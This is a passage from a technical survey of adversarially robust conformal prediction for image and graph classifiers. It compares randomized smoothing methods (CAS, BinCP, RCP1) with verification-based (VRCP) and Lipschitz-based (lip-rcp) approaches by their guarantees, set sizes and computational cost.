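The average score over noisy copies of an image does not show how much the individual scores vary. A label that scores 0.3 on every copy has the same average as one that scores 0 on 70% of the copies and 1 on the rest, so RSCP gives both the same bound on how far an attack can raise the average. At $\varepsilon/\sigma = 0.5$, that bound is 0.49, up from 0.30 without an attack. The average can rise that far when the scores are 0 and 1, but it cannot change when every score is 0.3.

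### CAS: bounding the whole distribution

CAS, short for "CDF-aware sets", is the method that Zargarbashi and colleagues proposed in 2024. It divides the range of scores into bins and bounds the share of noisy copies below each cut separately. Let the cuts be $0 = b_1 < b_2 < \dots < b_m = 1$, and let $p_j$ be the probability that a noisy copy of the clean input scores at most $b_j$. Whether a copy does so is a yes-or-no outcome, and an attack within radius $\varepsilon$ can lower its probability to no less than $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_j) - \varepsilon/\sigma)$. To get from these probabilities to an average, CAS treats every copy as if it scored at the upper end of its bin:

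$$\bar S(\tilde x, y) \;\le\; 1 - \sum_{j=2}^{m-1} \Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_j) - \frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\Big)\,(b_{j+1} - b_j).$$

Suppose a label scores 0.2 on half the copies and 0.4 on the other half. At $\varepsilon/\sigma = 0.5$, an attack can reduce the share of copies that score 0.2 from 50% to 31%. With cuts at 0.2 and 0.4, the average rises from 0.30 to at most 0.34, compared with 0.49 under the RSCP bound. Wider bins make the CAS bound looser, and it is no tighter than the RSCP bound when every copy scores exactly 0 or 1. Zargarbashi and colleagues expect their bound to improve Yan and colleagues' method too, but the gain is probably small because PTT pushes nearly all scores to 0 or 1.

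In the experiments, CAS gave smaller prediction sets than RSCP at every radius. The difference grew with the radius, especially on ImageNet and on Cora-ML, a graph dataset. These comparisons used 10,000 noise samples per input and did not correct for sampling error. With the correction applied on CIFAR-10 at $\sigma = 0.25$, RSCP returned almost all ten labels at large radii, while the CAS sets stayed small.

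### Noise for graphs and other binary data

Gaussian noise does not suit binary data, so Bojchevski, Gasteiger and Günnemann (2020) developed sparse smoothing, which flips each 0 with probability $p_0$ and each 1 with probability $p_1$. For a node with 50 ones among 3,000 binary attributes, setting $p_0 = 0.01$ and $p_1 = 0.6$ adds about 30 ones and removes about 30. Flipping every bit with probability 0.6 would add nearly 1,800 ones and obscure the original data.

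The certificate depends only on the bits the adversary changes, because the noise on all other bits has the same distribution before and after the attack. If the adversary changes a single 1 to 0, that bit is 0 in 60% of the noisy copies of the clean input and in 99% of the noisy copies of the altered one, so copies with a 0 there become 1.65 times as likely. In the worst case, a label's average score of 0.30 comes entirely from those copies, and the attack raises it to about 0.50.

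Adding a single 1 can do more damage, because copies with a 1 in that position go from 1% to 40% of the total. If the label scores 1 on all of them, their contribution to the average rises from 0.01 to 0.40. The other copies contributed 0.29 to the old average, but they are now less likely, so their contribution shrinks to 0.18 and the new average is 0.58.

When more bits change, the method groups the noisy copies by how many of those bits differ from the clean input, which gives $r_a + r_d + 1$ groups. The worst case assigns the score first to the groups that gain the most probability, and continues in order until it has used up the clean average. CAS does the same calculation for each cut, which takes at most a few milliseconds.

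Zargarbashi and Bojchevski point out that the defender in these graph experiments has the clean graph during training and could achieve perfect robustness by memorizing it. The results therefore compare certificates but don't show how well a deployed system would do. When new nodes arrive later, an altered test node can also change the scores of calibration nodes linked to it, and neither CAS nor its successor BinCP covers that case.

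### BinCP: a single cut

CAS has to estimate a whole distribution for each calibration example. On ImageNet, with 2,000 noise samples and a 90% target, the correction for sampling error enlarged its sets to all 1,000 labels. BinCP, the 2025 method of Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, keeps only one cut. A noisy copy passes for label $y$ if its score is at most $\tau$, and the label's pass rate is

$$P(x, y) = \Pr_v\big[S(x + v, y) \le \tau\big].$$

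The procedure is:

1. Choose a required pass rate $p$. The image experiments use 0.6.
2. For each calibration example, find the 60th percentile of the true label's noisy scores. This is the lowest cutoff at which 60% of the copies pass.
3. Treat these percentiles as ordinary nonconformity scores and take their usual quantile as $\tau$.
4. Lower the required pass rate to $p^{\downarrow} = \Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \varepsilon/\sigma)$.
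5. For a test input, return every label whose pass rate is at least $p^{\downarrow}$.

By the rank argument, the true label of a clean test example has a pass rate of at least $p$ with probability at least $1 - \alpha$. When it does, every allowed $\tilde x$ satisfies

$$P(\tilde x, Y) \;\ge\; \Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}\big(P(X, Y)\big) - \frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\Big) \;\ge\; \Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\Big) = p^{\downarrow}.$$

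The second inequality holds because a higher clean pass rate gives a higher lower bound. The formula for $p^{\downarrow}$ does not involve the network, the image or the label, so the defender evaluates it once. If $p = 0.60$ and $\varepsilon/\sigma = 0.5$, then $p^{\downarrow} = \Phi(\Phi^{-1}(0.60) - 0.5) \approx \Phi(-0.25) \approx 0.40$. A label that passes on 45% of the copies would therefore be left out of the clean set but included in the robust one.

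RSCP also needs to shift its threshold only once. BinCP's advantage is that a pass rate fully describes a yes-or-no outcome, so no information about the distribution is lost in the bound. BinCP's score can also be unbounded, such as a network's logits, although logits gave larger sets than HPS in the CIFAR-10 experiments.

### Why 150 samples can be enough

The defender still must estimate pass rates from a finite number of copies. The number of passes among $m$ independent copies follows a binomial distribution, so BinCP can use the Clopper-Pearson interval, which is computed directly from that distribution. Its lower limit is the pass rate at which a count at least as high as the observed one would occur with a small probability $\delta$. Like CAS, BinCP splits a total failure probability $\eta$ among the calibration examples and the test labels, and calibrates at $1 - \alpha + \eta$.

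With 150 copies and $\delta = 0.00001$, the correction works out as follows:

- An observed pass rate of 60% in calibration guarantees a true rate of only about 42%.
- The attack can lower 42% to about 24%.
- A test label stays in the set if its count is still compatible with a true rate of 24%, which takes about 16 passes out of 150, or 11%.

With 10,000 copies the final cutoff would be about 36%, and with exact pass rates it would be 40%. The loss of precision matters only for labels that pass on between 11% and 36% of the copies. If the network is fairly consistent under noise, most wrong labels pass on almost no copies, so the set barely grows.

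The Clopper-Pearson interval is also much tighter near 0% and 100%. If none of 2,000 copies scores above a given cut, it limits the true share above that cut to about 0.6% at the same $\delta$. The inequality that CAS uses, which must hold for all cuts at once, allows more than 5%. An attack at $\varepsilon/\sigma = 0.5$ could raise these shares to about 2% and 13%.

The table gives average set sizes on CIFAR-10 for a ResNet-110, with a 90% coverage target and HPS scores. The figures for 150 samples combine set sizes and differences that Zargarbashi and colleagues published later in 2025, so they come from separate runs.

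| Noise $\sigma$ | Radius $\varepsilon$ | CAS, 2,000 samples | BinCP, 2,000 samples | BinCP, 150 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.12 | 2.18 | 1.95 | about 2.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.79 | 2.39 | about 3.1 |
| 0.25 | 0.37 | 3.87 | 2.86 | about 3.9 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 7.82 | 3.48 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 3.27 | 2.84 | about 3.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 4.22 | 3.52 | about 4.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 5.71 | 4.29 | about 5.9 |

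With 150 samples, BinCP gives sets that are usually a little larger than those of CAS with 2,000. Earlier methods commonly used around 10,000 samples. However, 150 samples are not always enough. At $\sigma = 0.25$ and radius 0.50, the required pass rate is so low that even a label with no passes among 150 copies stays in the set. A higher coverage target favours BinCP more strongly. At 95% coverage, with $\sigma = 0.25$, radius 0.25 and 2,000 samples, its sets held 3.3 labels on average, compared with 6.7 for CAS.

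BinCP's advantage over RSCP+ depends on how many labelled examples are available. Yan and colleagues used 5,250 labelled images for tuning and calibration, and their RSCP+ with PTT and 2,048 samples gave sets about as small as BinCP's at nearly the same radius. When Zargarbashi and Bojchevski reran RSCP+ with PTT using about 380 labelled images, BinCP gave smaller sets. Applying BinCP to PTT scores made its sets slightly smaller still at larger radii.

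### An exact version for ℓ1 perturbations

BinCP can eliminate sampling error for perturbations limited in $\ell_1$ norm (the sum of the absolute changes to the pixels). It uses a scheme by Levine and Feizi (2021) in which each pixel's noise is uniform on an interval of length $2\lambda$. An attack of size $\varepsilon$ can then lower a pass rate by at most $\varepsilon/(2\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.25$, for example, a required pass rate of 0.60 becomes 0.35.

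In this scheme, a single random number determines the noise on every pixel. Since digital images have a finite number of brightness levels, only a limited number of noise patterns can occur, and the defender runs the network on each of them. The pass rate is then exact and needs no confidence interval, but computing it still requires running the network many times. On CIFAR-10, the resulting sets were much smaller than those from Gaussian noise at the same radius, but the Gaussian sets have a stronger guarantee because they also protect against $\ell_2$ perturbations of that radius.

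### RCP1: one noisy pass

All these methods estimate some property of a label's noisy scores and certify it. RCP1, which Zargarbashi and colleagues introduced in 2025, certifies the coverage probability instead and needs no estimate. The defender adds one fresh noise sample to each calibration input, scores the true label once, and takes the usual quantile at a higher coverage level,

$$1 - \alpha' = \Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(1 - \alpha) + \frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\Big).$$

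With a 90% target and $\varepsilon/\sigma = 0.5$, this level is 96.3%. At test time, the defender adds one noise sample to the input, runs the network once, and returns every label that scores at most $\tau$. The paper's pseudocode takes the quantile at the original level $1 - \alpha$, but this is apparently a misprint, since the proof requires $1 - \alpha'$.

For the proof, fix the calibration data, their noise, and a clean test example, so that only the test noise is random. Let $\beta$ be the probability, over that noise, that the prediction set contains the true label.

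1. Independent noise keeps the examples exchangeable, so by the rank argument the average of $\beta$ over examples and calibration sets is at least $1 - \alpha'$.
2. For any fixed noisy input, the true label is either in the set or not. The bound for yes-or-no outcomes therefore applies, and an attack can lower $\beta$ to no less than $g(\beta) = \Phi(\Phi^{-1}(\beta) - \varepsilon/\sigma)$.
3. The function $g$ is increasing and convex, so the average of $g(\beta)$ is at least $g$ of the average, which is at least $g(1 - \alpha') = 1 - \alpha$.

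Because of the convexity, the worst case occurs when $\beta$ is the same for every example. If $\beta = 0.9$ throughout, an attack at $\varepsilon/\sigma = 0.5$ could lower coverage to 78%. If half the examples have $\beta = 1$ and half have $\beta = 0.8$, the average is still 0.9, but coverage cannot fall below about 82%. The bound is so conservative because a network that handles noise well covers most images almost always and a few almost never, and an attack can lower coverage only slightly on either kind.

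RCP1's guarantee is weaker for individual images than BinCP's. BinCP with exact pass rates keeps the true label in the attacked image's set whenever it was in the clean image's set. RCP1 guarantees only that coverage averages at least 90% over images and noise, even if the adversary picks the worst perturbation for each image. RCP1 can also return different sets for the same image, and its set sizes vary noticeably more than BinCP's at 150 samples.

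On CIFAR-10 with the ResNet and a 90% target, RCP1 matched BinCP at these sample counts:

| Noise $\sigma$ | Radius $\varepsilon$ | RCP1 set size | Samples BinCP needs to match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.12 | 2.65 | 100 to 150 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 4.18 | 60 to 70 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 2.94 | more than 200 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 3.74 | 150 to 200 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 5.30 | 90 to 100 |

At $\sigma = 0.25$ and radius 0.37, RCP1 returned all ten labels, while BinCP with 150 samples returned about four. RCP1 returned every label because a finite threshold at the raised level of 99.7% requires about 350 calibration images, and the experiment had about 205. More calibration data would fix this without adding computation at test time.

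On ImageNet, with a ResNet-50, $\sigma = 0.5$ and radius 0.25, the average RCP1 set contained 34 labels, and 43% of sets had ten or fewer. RSCP+ with PTT needed between 256 and 512 samples per image to match that average at the same radius and noise level. At radius 0.5, the RCP1 average rose to 98 labels.

The time saved matters most for large models. Zargarbashi and colleagues also tested a 552-million-parameter diffusion model, which removes the noise from an image, followed by a 305-million-parameter vision transformer. They estimate that processing 1,000 ImageNet images on an H100 graphics card takes 33 seconds with one sample per image, 35 minutes with 64, and 71 minutes with 128. Using one sample therefore leaves a defender time to run a better model.

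RCP1 also works for regression, since its certificate concerns only whether the set contains the true value. Zargarbashi and colleagues extend it to conformal risk control. In street scenes, they marked the areas that might contain a car, limiting the expected share of missed car pixels to 15%. Protection at radius 0.06 increased the marked area from 8.3% to 11.0% of the image; cars filled 5.4%. These figures come from a single run on 300 images.

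### If the adversary can predict the noise

RSCP+, CAS, BinCP with sampling and RCP1 all assume that the adversary chooses $\tilde x$ without knowing the noise that the defender will add. For RCP1, only the test noise has to stay secret. The proof averages over the test noise but holds the calibration noise constant, so the adversary may know the calibration noise.

An artificial example shows that an adversary who knows the noise can break the guarantee. Suppose inputs have 1,000 coordinates, every clean input is zero, $\sigma = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$. The set omits the true label whenever any coordinate of the noisy input is larger than 4.12 in absolute value. Without an attack this happens about 3.7% of the time, in line with the raised level of 96.3%. If an adversary pushes one coordinate outward without knowing the noise, the miss rate stays below 4%, because that coordinate is rarely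 the one close to the limit. An adversary who knows the noise can push the coordinate that is largest in absolute value, which succeeds whenever that coordinate is already above 3.62. The miss rate then rises to about 26%, while the guarantee allows 10%.

An adversary who knows the noise can attack RCP1 with ordinary PGD, because RCP1 is then effectively an undefended predictor with a fixed offset added to its input. BinCP is harder to attack this way because the perturbation has to work on many of the 150 copies at once. But its Clopper-Pearson limits assume that the copies are independent of $\tilde x$, so they no longer guarantee anything. The published attacks on RCP1 and BinCP do not measure this risk because they used PGDSmooth, which averages over its own noise.

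A deployed system could make its noise predictable by reusing a seed, or by computing the seed from the image so that results are reproducible. An adversary who knows how the seed is computed could then try many altered images offline. Only the exact $\ell_1$ version of BinCP does not depend on keeping the noise secret, because it evaluates every noise pattern.

Secret noise does not help if the adversary can resubmit an image and keep the result it prefers. The adversary can then search for a miss as it would search for natural misses, but it needs only one image. RCP1 is the most vulnerable to repeated attempts. With BinCP, they change the outcome only for labels close to the cutoff.

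### What the base model needs

None of these methods requires access to the network's parameters, but like RSCP they give useful set sizes only if the network classifies well under noise. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski measured what happens when the noise in training differs from the noise in the defence. These are CIFAR-10 set sizes at radius 0.25 with a 90% target and 2,000 samples:

| Noise in training | Noise in the defence | CAS | BinCP |
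|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.25 | 10 | 6.32 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.79 | 2.39 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 4.10 | 3.25 |
| 0.12 | 0.50 | 10 | 9.22 |

Training with less noise than the defence uses is much worse than training with more. When training used less noise, CAS returned all ten labels at every radius, while BinCP still excluded some labels in most cases.

Instead of training the classifier on noisy images, the defender can put a denoiser in front of it. In the RCP1 experiments, a diffusion model cleaned the images before they reached the vision transformer, so the defender could use a standard pretrained classifier. This adds a second large model to every forward pass. The extra computation is manageable with one sample per image but adds up quickly with a hundred.

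## Robust sets from network verification and Lipschitz bounds

Smoothing uses only a network's outputs, so it works with any network. A defender who also has the weights can bound the outputs directly, either by running a verifier on a trained network or by training a network whose output cannot change quickly as its input changes. Both approaches are deterministic, so the defender has no noise to keep secret.

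### Bounding a network's outputs over a ball

A verifier takes a network, an input and a perturbation radius, and returns lower and upper limits on each output that hold for every input within that radius. A complete verifier finds the exact limits, but *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that this problem is NP-complete for ordinary networks, which rules out fast exact answers at any useful size. Incomplete verifiers return limits that are valid but wider than necessary, which makes the prediction sets larger without reducing coverage.

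The simplest incomplete method is interval propagation. A unit with weights $(1, -2)$ and input $(0.5, 0.2)$ outputs $0.5 - 0.4 = 0.1$. If the adversary can change each coordinate by up to 0.1 (an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.1), the first coordinate lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and the second between 0.1 and 0.3. The output then ranges from $0.4 - 2 \times 0.3 = -0.2$ to $0.6 - 2 \times 0.1 = 0.4$.

Most networks then apply a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Its output never decreases as its input grows, so the verifier can find the new range by applying the ReLU to both ends of the old one, which gives 0 to 0.4. The verifier then repeats the calculation for the next layer, using these new ranges as input.

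This is exact for a single unit, but combining several units introduces error. Suppose a second unit computes $x_1 + x_2$, which lies between 0.5 and 0.9, and the network's output is the first unit (after its ReLU) minus the second. Interval propagation subtracts the second unit's minimum from the first unit's maximum and gets an upper limit of $0.4 - 0.5 = -0.1$. No input produces both values, because the first unit reaches its maximum only at $x_1 = 0.6$ and the second reaches its minimum only at $x_1 = 0.4$. The true maximum is $-0.3$.

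CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues published in 2018, reduces this error by expressing the limits as linear functions of the input. Linear units pose no difficulty, and neither does a ReLU whose range is entirely positive or entirely negative. When the range includes zero, CROWN encloses the ReLU between two straight lines. For a unit value $z$ between $-0.2$ and 0.4, these can be

$$z \;\le\; \operatorname{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \tfrac{2}{3}(z + 0.2).$$

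The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph over the range. Substituting it gives

$$\text{output} \;\le\; \tfrac{2}{3}(x_1 - 2x_2 + 0.2) - (x_1 + x_2) \;\approx\; 0.13 - 0.33\,x_1 - 2.33\,x_2 .$$

The right-hand side has a maximum of about $-0.23$ over the ball, at $x_1 = 0.4$ and $x_2 = 0.1$. This bound is tighter than $-0.1$ because $x_1$ now has the same value in both units. The remaining gap to $-0.3$ comes from replacing the ReLU with a line.

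Every ReLU whose range includes zero adds a gap of this kind. The gaps widen the ranges in the next layer, so more of those ranges include zero and the two lines for each are further apart, which makes the error compound with depth. A slower variant, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes of the lower lines to tighten the final limits, but it still replaces each ReLU with lines.

### VRCP

*Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (VRCP) uses these limits to bound the HPS score. An upper limit on a label's probability gives a lower limit on its score, and vice versa. VRCP-I ("robust inference"), the test-time form, verifies every test input. VRCP-C ("robust calibration"), the calibration-time form, verifies each calibration input once.

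The coverage proofs only require the limits to hold throughout the ball, so VRCP works with any norm that the verifier supports. The norm affects how far a linear function's output can move. For the unit with weights $(1, -2)$ and radius 0.1, the output can move by 0.3 under $\ell_\infty$, by about 0.22 under $\ell_2$ ($0.1 \times \sqrt{5}$), and by 0.2 under $\ell_1$, where the adversary's best attack changes only the second coordinate.

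VRCP also extends to regression, for which RSCP is unsuitable because it needs scores between 0 and 1. The network predicts a low quantile $f_{\text{lo}}(x)$ and a high quantile $f_{\text{hi}}(x)$ of the answer, and the score measures how far the true value lies outside them:

$$S(x, y) = \max\{f_{\text{lo}}(x) - y,\; y - f_{\text{hi}}(x)\}.$$

If the network predicts quantiles of 2.0 and 5.0 for the altered input and $\tau = 0.3$, the standard interval runs from 1.7 to 5.3. Suppose the verifier finds that, on the clean input, the low quantile could have been as low as 1.8 and the high quantile as high as 5.4. VRCP-I then returns the interval from 1.5 to 5.7. VRCP-C instead starts from the predicted quantiles, 2.0 and 5.0, and widens the interval by a larger threshold.

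### What VRCP costs in set size

The classification experiments use small convolutional networks with four to six layers, trained on clean images. A 100-step PGD attack perturbed the test images within an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.03 on CIFAR-10 and 0.02 on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. The table gives coverage and average set size under attack, with a 90% coverage target. RSCP+ used 1,024 noise samples per image.

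| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 87.8%, 1.72 | 89.0%, 6.70 | 88.6%, 38.2 |
| RSCP+ | 100%, 10 | 100%, 100 | 100%, 200 |
| RSCP+ with PTT | 98.3%, 8.36 | 92.5%, 26.4 | 93.1%, 90.6 |
| VRCP-I | 98.6%, 4.45 | 97.1%, 22.5 | 95.8%, 72.5 |
| VRCP-C | 99.5%, 5.02 | 98.3%, 23.7 | 96.5%, 77.8 |

VRCP's sets are smaller than those of RSCP+ on every dataset, and their average size varies much less between random splits of the data. On CIFAR-100, the 95% confidence interval for the average set size is about ±0.1 labels for VRCP-I and ±9.7 for RSCP+ with PTT. In some splits, RSCP+ with PTT returned every label.

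At these radii, though, the attack lowered standard coverage by only about one to two points. To make up for a two-point loss on CIFAR-10, VRCP-I increased the average set size from 1.7 labels to 4.5. A stronger attack might have lowered standard coverage further, but VRCP's coverage of 98.6% to 99.5% suggests that the verifier allowed for much larger score changes than PGD could produce.

All methods in the table use the same networks and radii, but the networks were trained without noise, which puts smoothing at a disadvantage. The noise scale was also small, at $\sigma = 2\varepsilon$. With a network trained for $\sigma = 0.25$, the allowance at $\varepsilon = 0.03$ would be only $\varepsilon/\sigma = 0.12$ instead of 0.5. The comparison is fair only for a defender who has to protect an existing classifier and cannot choose how to train it.

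With a noise-trained ResNet and the same number of samples, Yan and colleagues' RSCP+ sets on CIFAR-10 were less than half the size of VRCP-I's, even though the RSCP+ radius was four times as large. Higher accuracy does not seem to explain the difference, because the VRCP network's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images was 76.5%, about the same as that of a ResNet trained with noise at $\sigma = 0.25$.

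Verification was also slower than sampling on the CIFAR datasets. With α-CROWN, computing the limits took about 0.5 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and 7.2 seconds on CIFAR-100, whereas smoothed scores took 0.09 seconds. With ordinary CROWN on TinyImageNet, the times were similar, at 0.2 and 0.24 seconds. At 7.2 seconds per image, VRCP-C takes nine hours to verify the 4,500 CIFAR-100 calibration images, but predictions afterwards take no longer than usual. VRCP-I runs verification for every prediction, which takes 7.2 seconds each time.

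The regression experiments use simulated worlds in which agents move around landmarks. From the starting positions, a three-layer network predicts quantiles of the total reward over the next five steps. The paper reports three tasks, each with 2,000 calibration examples, and uses a single gradient step to attack the inputs. These are the results for the task called Adversary, where two agents try to reach a goal while avoiding a third:

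| $\ell_\infty$ radius | Standard: coverage, length | VRCP-I | VRCP-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 87.1%, 0.480 | 92.8%, 0.605 | 91.0%, 0.534 |
| 0.02 | 83.4%, 0.484 | 95.1%, 0.673 | 92.3%, 0.606 |
| 0.04 | 74.5%, 0.490 | 98.5%, 0.855 | 96.6%, 0.806 |

Robustness enlarges the prediction sets less here than in classification. At the largest radius, VRCP-C raised coverage by 22 points with intervals about 65% longer. The network is small, so the verifier's bounds loosen over only a few layers. However, the attack is weak, and a stronger one could further lower the coverage of standard conformal prediction.

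VRCP has not scaled to large networks. According to the VRCP paper, complete verification would take too long for them, and incomplete verification would give bounds too loose to be useful. CROWN ran out of memory when Massena and colleagues tried it on a CIFAR-10 network with 10.7 million parameters.

### Networks that cannot change quickly

RSCP's transformed average has a known Lipschitz constant, but the defender has to estimate the average from samples. If the network itself has a known Lipschitz constant $L$, its output moves at most $L$ times as far as its input, so a single forward pass is enough to compute the output and bound how far an attack can move it.

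The Lipschitz constant of a network is at most the product of its layers' constants. A linear layer's constant is the spectral norm of its weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. The constant is $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$ for the unit with weights $(1, -2)$ and 1 for a ReLU. Most networks have a finite constant, but the product is usually far too large to be useful. Ten layers that each stretch by up to 3 give a bound of 59,049, even if no input is stretched by 3 at every layer.

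Lipschitz-bounded networks keep every layer's constant at 1, so the product is 1 too. Brau and colleagues describe three ways to enforce this during training:

- Add a penalty for weight matrices that stretch or shrink vectors. The penalty only brings the constant close to 1, so it gives no strict guarantee.
- Compute the weights from unconstrained parameters with a formula that always yields a valid layer. For example, the matrix exponential of $\theta - \theta^\top$ preserves lengths whatever $\theta$ is, so training can change $\theta$ freely.
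- Change the training algorithm so that every update leads from one valid weight matrix to another.

Many of these designs use orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of every vector, because a constant of 1 per layer does not guarantee a tight overall bound. Suppose one layer halves horizontal distances and the next halves vertical ones. Each has a constant of 1, so the product is 1, but together they halve every distance. With orthogonal layers, the product of the constants is exact for the linear part of the network.

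The constraint excludes standard transformers because an attention layer multiplies its input by weights that depend on that input, so its output can change arbitrarily fast. Replacements with a finite Lipschitz constant exist, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

Training also has to change, because a network with Lipschitz constant 1 must give similar outputs for similar images, and an ordinary loss can leave the classes only slightly apart. The certificates are then valid but cover only tiny perturbations. Training therefore uses a loss that widens the gap between the true label's output and the others. Accuracy on clean images often falls as a result. One constrained CIFAR-10 network in the experiments of Massena and colleagues reached 72.6%, whereas unconstrained networks easily exceed 90%.

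### From a Lipschitz constant to a prediction set

The method that Massena and colleagues propose, lip-rcp, scores a label by its own logit $f(x)_y$, using the sigmoid function with a fixed offset $b$ and temperature $T$:

$$S(x, y) = 1 - \operatorname{sig}\!\left(\frac{f(x)_y - b}{T}\right).$$

If each logit has Lipschitz constant $L$, an attack within radius $\varepsilon$ moves it by at most $L\varepsilon$. The sigmoid's slope is at most $1/(4T)$, so the score moves by at most $M = L\varepsilon/(4T)$. With $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.03$ and $T = 0.1$, $M$ is 0.075, which raises a threshold of 0.80 to 0.875.

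That allowance assumes the sigmoid is at its steepest everywhere. Massena and colleagues also give a tighter version that shifts the logit before applying the sigmoid, which raises the threshold only to about 0.84. The robust set then no longer depends on $b$ and $T$. If the standard set contains every label with a logit of at least $\theta$, the robust set contains every label with a logit of at least $\theta - L\varepsilon$.

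HPS can use the same network, but its worst-case bound is more conservative because a label's probability depends on all the logits. The bound has to allow the label's logit to rise by $L\varepsilon$ while every other logit falls by the same amount. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.03, with the same network and a 90% target, prediction sets averaged 2.38 labels with HPS and 1.72 with the sigmoid score. On a different network without an attack, the sigmoid score's sets were slightly larger, averaging 1.14 labels against 1.09 for HPS.

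After training, the defender can export the weights as those of an ordinary network, so the defence doesn't slow prediction. Training took about 10% longer on TinyImageNet.

### Set sizes on equal and unequal terms

Massena and colleagues ran one comparison on a single network, the one with 10.7 million parameters, at radius 0.03 on CIFAR-10:

| Method | Coverage | Set size | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
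| CAS, 1,024 samples | 94.6% | 2.30 | 2,615 s |
| lip-rcp | 92.8% | 1.89 | 10 s |
| VRCP with CROWN | out of memory | – | – |

Here lip-rcp gave smaller sets than CAS and took less than 1% of the time. However, the network suits lip-rcp because its layers were designed to have a Lipschitz constant of 1. Massena and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not tune the noise scale for CAS and that tuning it could improve the CAS result.

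The main comparisons of lip-rcp with other methods, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, use a different network for each method, so a smaller set may reflect the training and architecture as well as the certificate. On ImageNet at radius 0.02, lip-rcp returned 111 labels on average, with 97.4% coverage, and took 0.012 seconds per image. CAS returned all 1,000 labels and took 7.9 seconds per image, but it used a ResNet-50 trained without noise and only 200 calibration images. With 200 calibration images, lip-rcp's sets were only slightly larger, at 118.5 labels on average.

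CAS was a weak baseline on ImageNet, where other smoothing methods do much better. With noise-trained ResNet-50s at radius 0.25, RSCP+ with PTT produced sets averaging 10 labels, and RCP1 produced sets averaging 34. If all these papers measure pixels on the same scale, these sets were less than a third the size of lip-rcp's at more than twelve times the radius, and RCP1 used about as much computation per image as lip-rcp. The published ImageNet results therefore do not support Massena and colleagues' claim that lip-rcp outperforms the state of the art.

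Zargarbashi and colleagues, who developed RCP1, say that smoothing gives smaller sets than deterministic methods. The large-scale results support this, but the single-network comparison shows the opposite. An experiment outside conformal prediction, in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), helps explain the difference. It compares the two kinds of certificate on networks that label every pixel. With an unconstrained network, smoothing overtook the Lipschitz method at higher sampling budgets, such as 120 passes at radius 0.17. When both used the same Lipschitz-bounded network, smoothing needed more than 1,000 samples to do better, which made it about 2,000 times slower. Smoothing's advantage therefore seems to come mostly from allowing a more accurate network, rather than from a tighter bound.

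Certificates for single predictions on ImageNet show the same pattern. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* reports that smoothing with 2,000 passes classified 56% of images correctly with a certificate at radius 0.14, compared with 35% for a deterministic method by Hu and colleagues that needs one pass. The two methods used different architectures.

### Checking undefended sets at every radius

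Auditing a standard predictor with the coverage bound of Massena and colleagues also takes little computation when a Lipschitz constant is known. If the true label's logit is 0.9, the set includes labels with logits of at least 0.6, and $L = 1$, no attack within radius 0.3 can remove the true label. One forward pass per example therefore gives its safe radius, whereas a verifier would have to recompute its limits for each radius. Sorting the safe radii shows how certified coverage declines as the attack radius grows.

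In Massena and colleagues' CIFAR-10 audit, which used 5,000 examples, the Lipschitz-bounded network had higher guaranteed coverage under attack than a small network audited with CROWN. Again, both the networks and the methods differed. On the larger datasets, including ImageNet with 35,000 audit examples, they could compute the bound only for Lipschitz-bounded networks.

### Choosing between the methods

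The methods also differ in what they require of the defender:

| | Verification | Lipschitz-bounded network | Smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to weights | yes | yes | no |
| Suitable networks | small ones, including existing ones | special layers and training, no standard attention | any that classify well under noise |
| Work per prediction | one pass (VRCP-C) or a verification (VRCP-I) | one pass | one noisy pass to thousands |
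| Norm | any the verifier supports | $\ell_2$ in lip-rcp | depends on the noise; $\ell_2$ for Gaussian |
| Secret test noise | no | no | usually |

A robustness bound for one norm implies a bound for another, so the choice of norm matters less than it may seem. An $\ell_\infty$ perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ on an image with $d$ pixel values has an $\ell_2$ length of at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$. VRCP's $\ell_\infty$ experiment on CIFAR-10 used a radius of 0.001 and gave sets averaging 2.26 labels with VRCP-I and 2.34 with VRCP-C. An $\ell_2$ defence at radius 0.055 would cover the same attacks, and smoothing handles radii several times that size. The common $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255 corresponds to an $\ell_2$ radius of 1.74, more than twice the largest radius in the BinCP results on CIFAR-10. That limit is also about thirty times the radius in VRCP's $\ell_\infty$ experiment.

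## Guarantees weaker than the worst case

Because robust prediction sets grow quickly with the radius, several methods drop the requirement that the set contain the true label at every input in the ball. They guarantee coverage for most perturbations, for particular attacks, or for limited changes in the distribution of scores. The sets are usually smaller, but their coverage can fall below the target level under some attacks that a worst-case guarantee would cover.

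### Most perturbations instead of all

Ghosh, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistically Robust Conformal Prediction*, replace the adversary with a random perturbation $v$. It comes from a chosen distribution on the ball and does not depend on the example. Their condition is

$$\Pr\big[\,Y \in C(X + v)\,\big] \ge 1 - \alpha,$$

where the probability also averages over $v$. Their algorithm, aPRCP, takes a quantile of quantiles:

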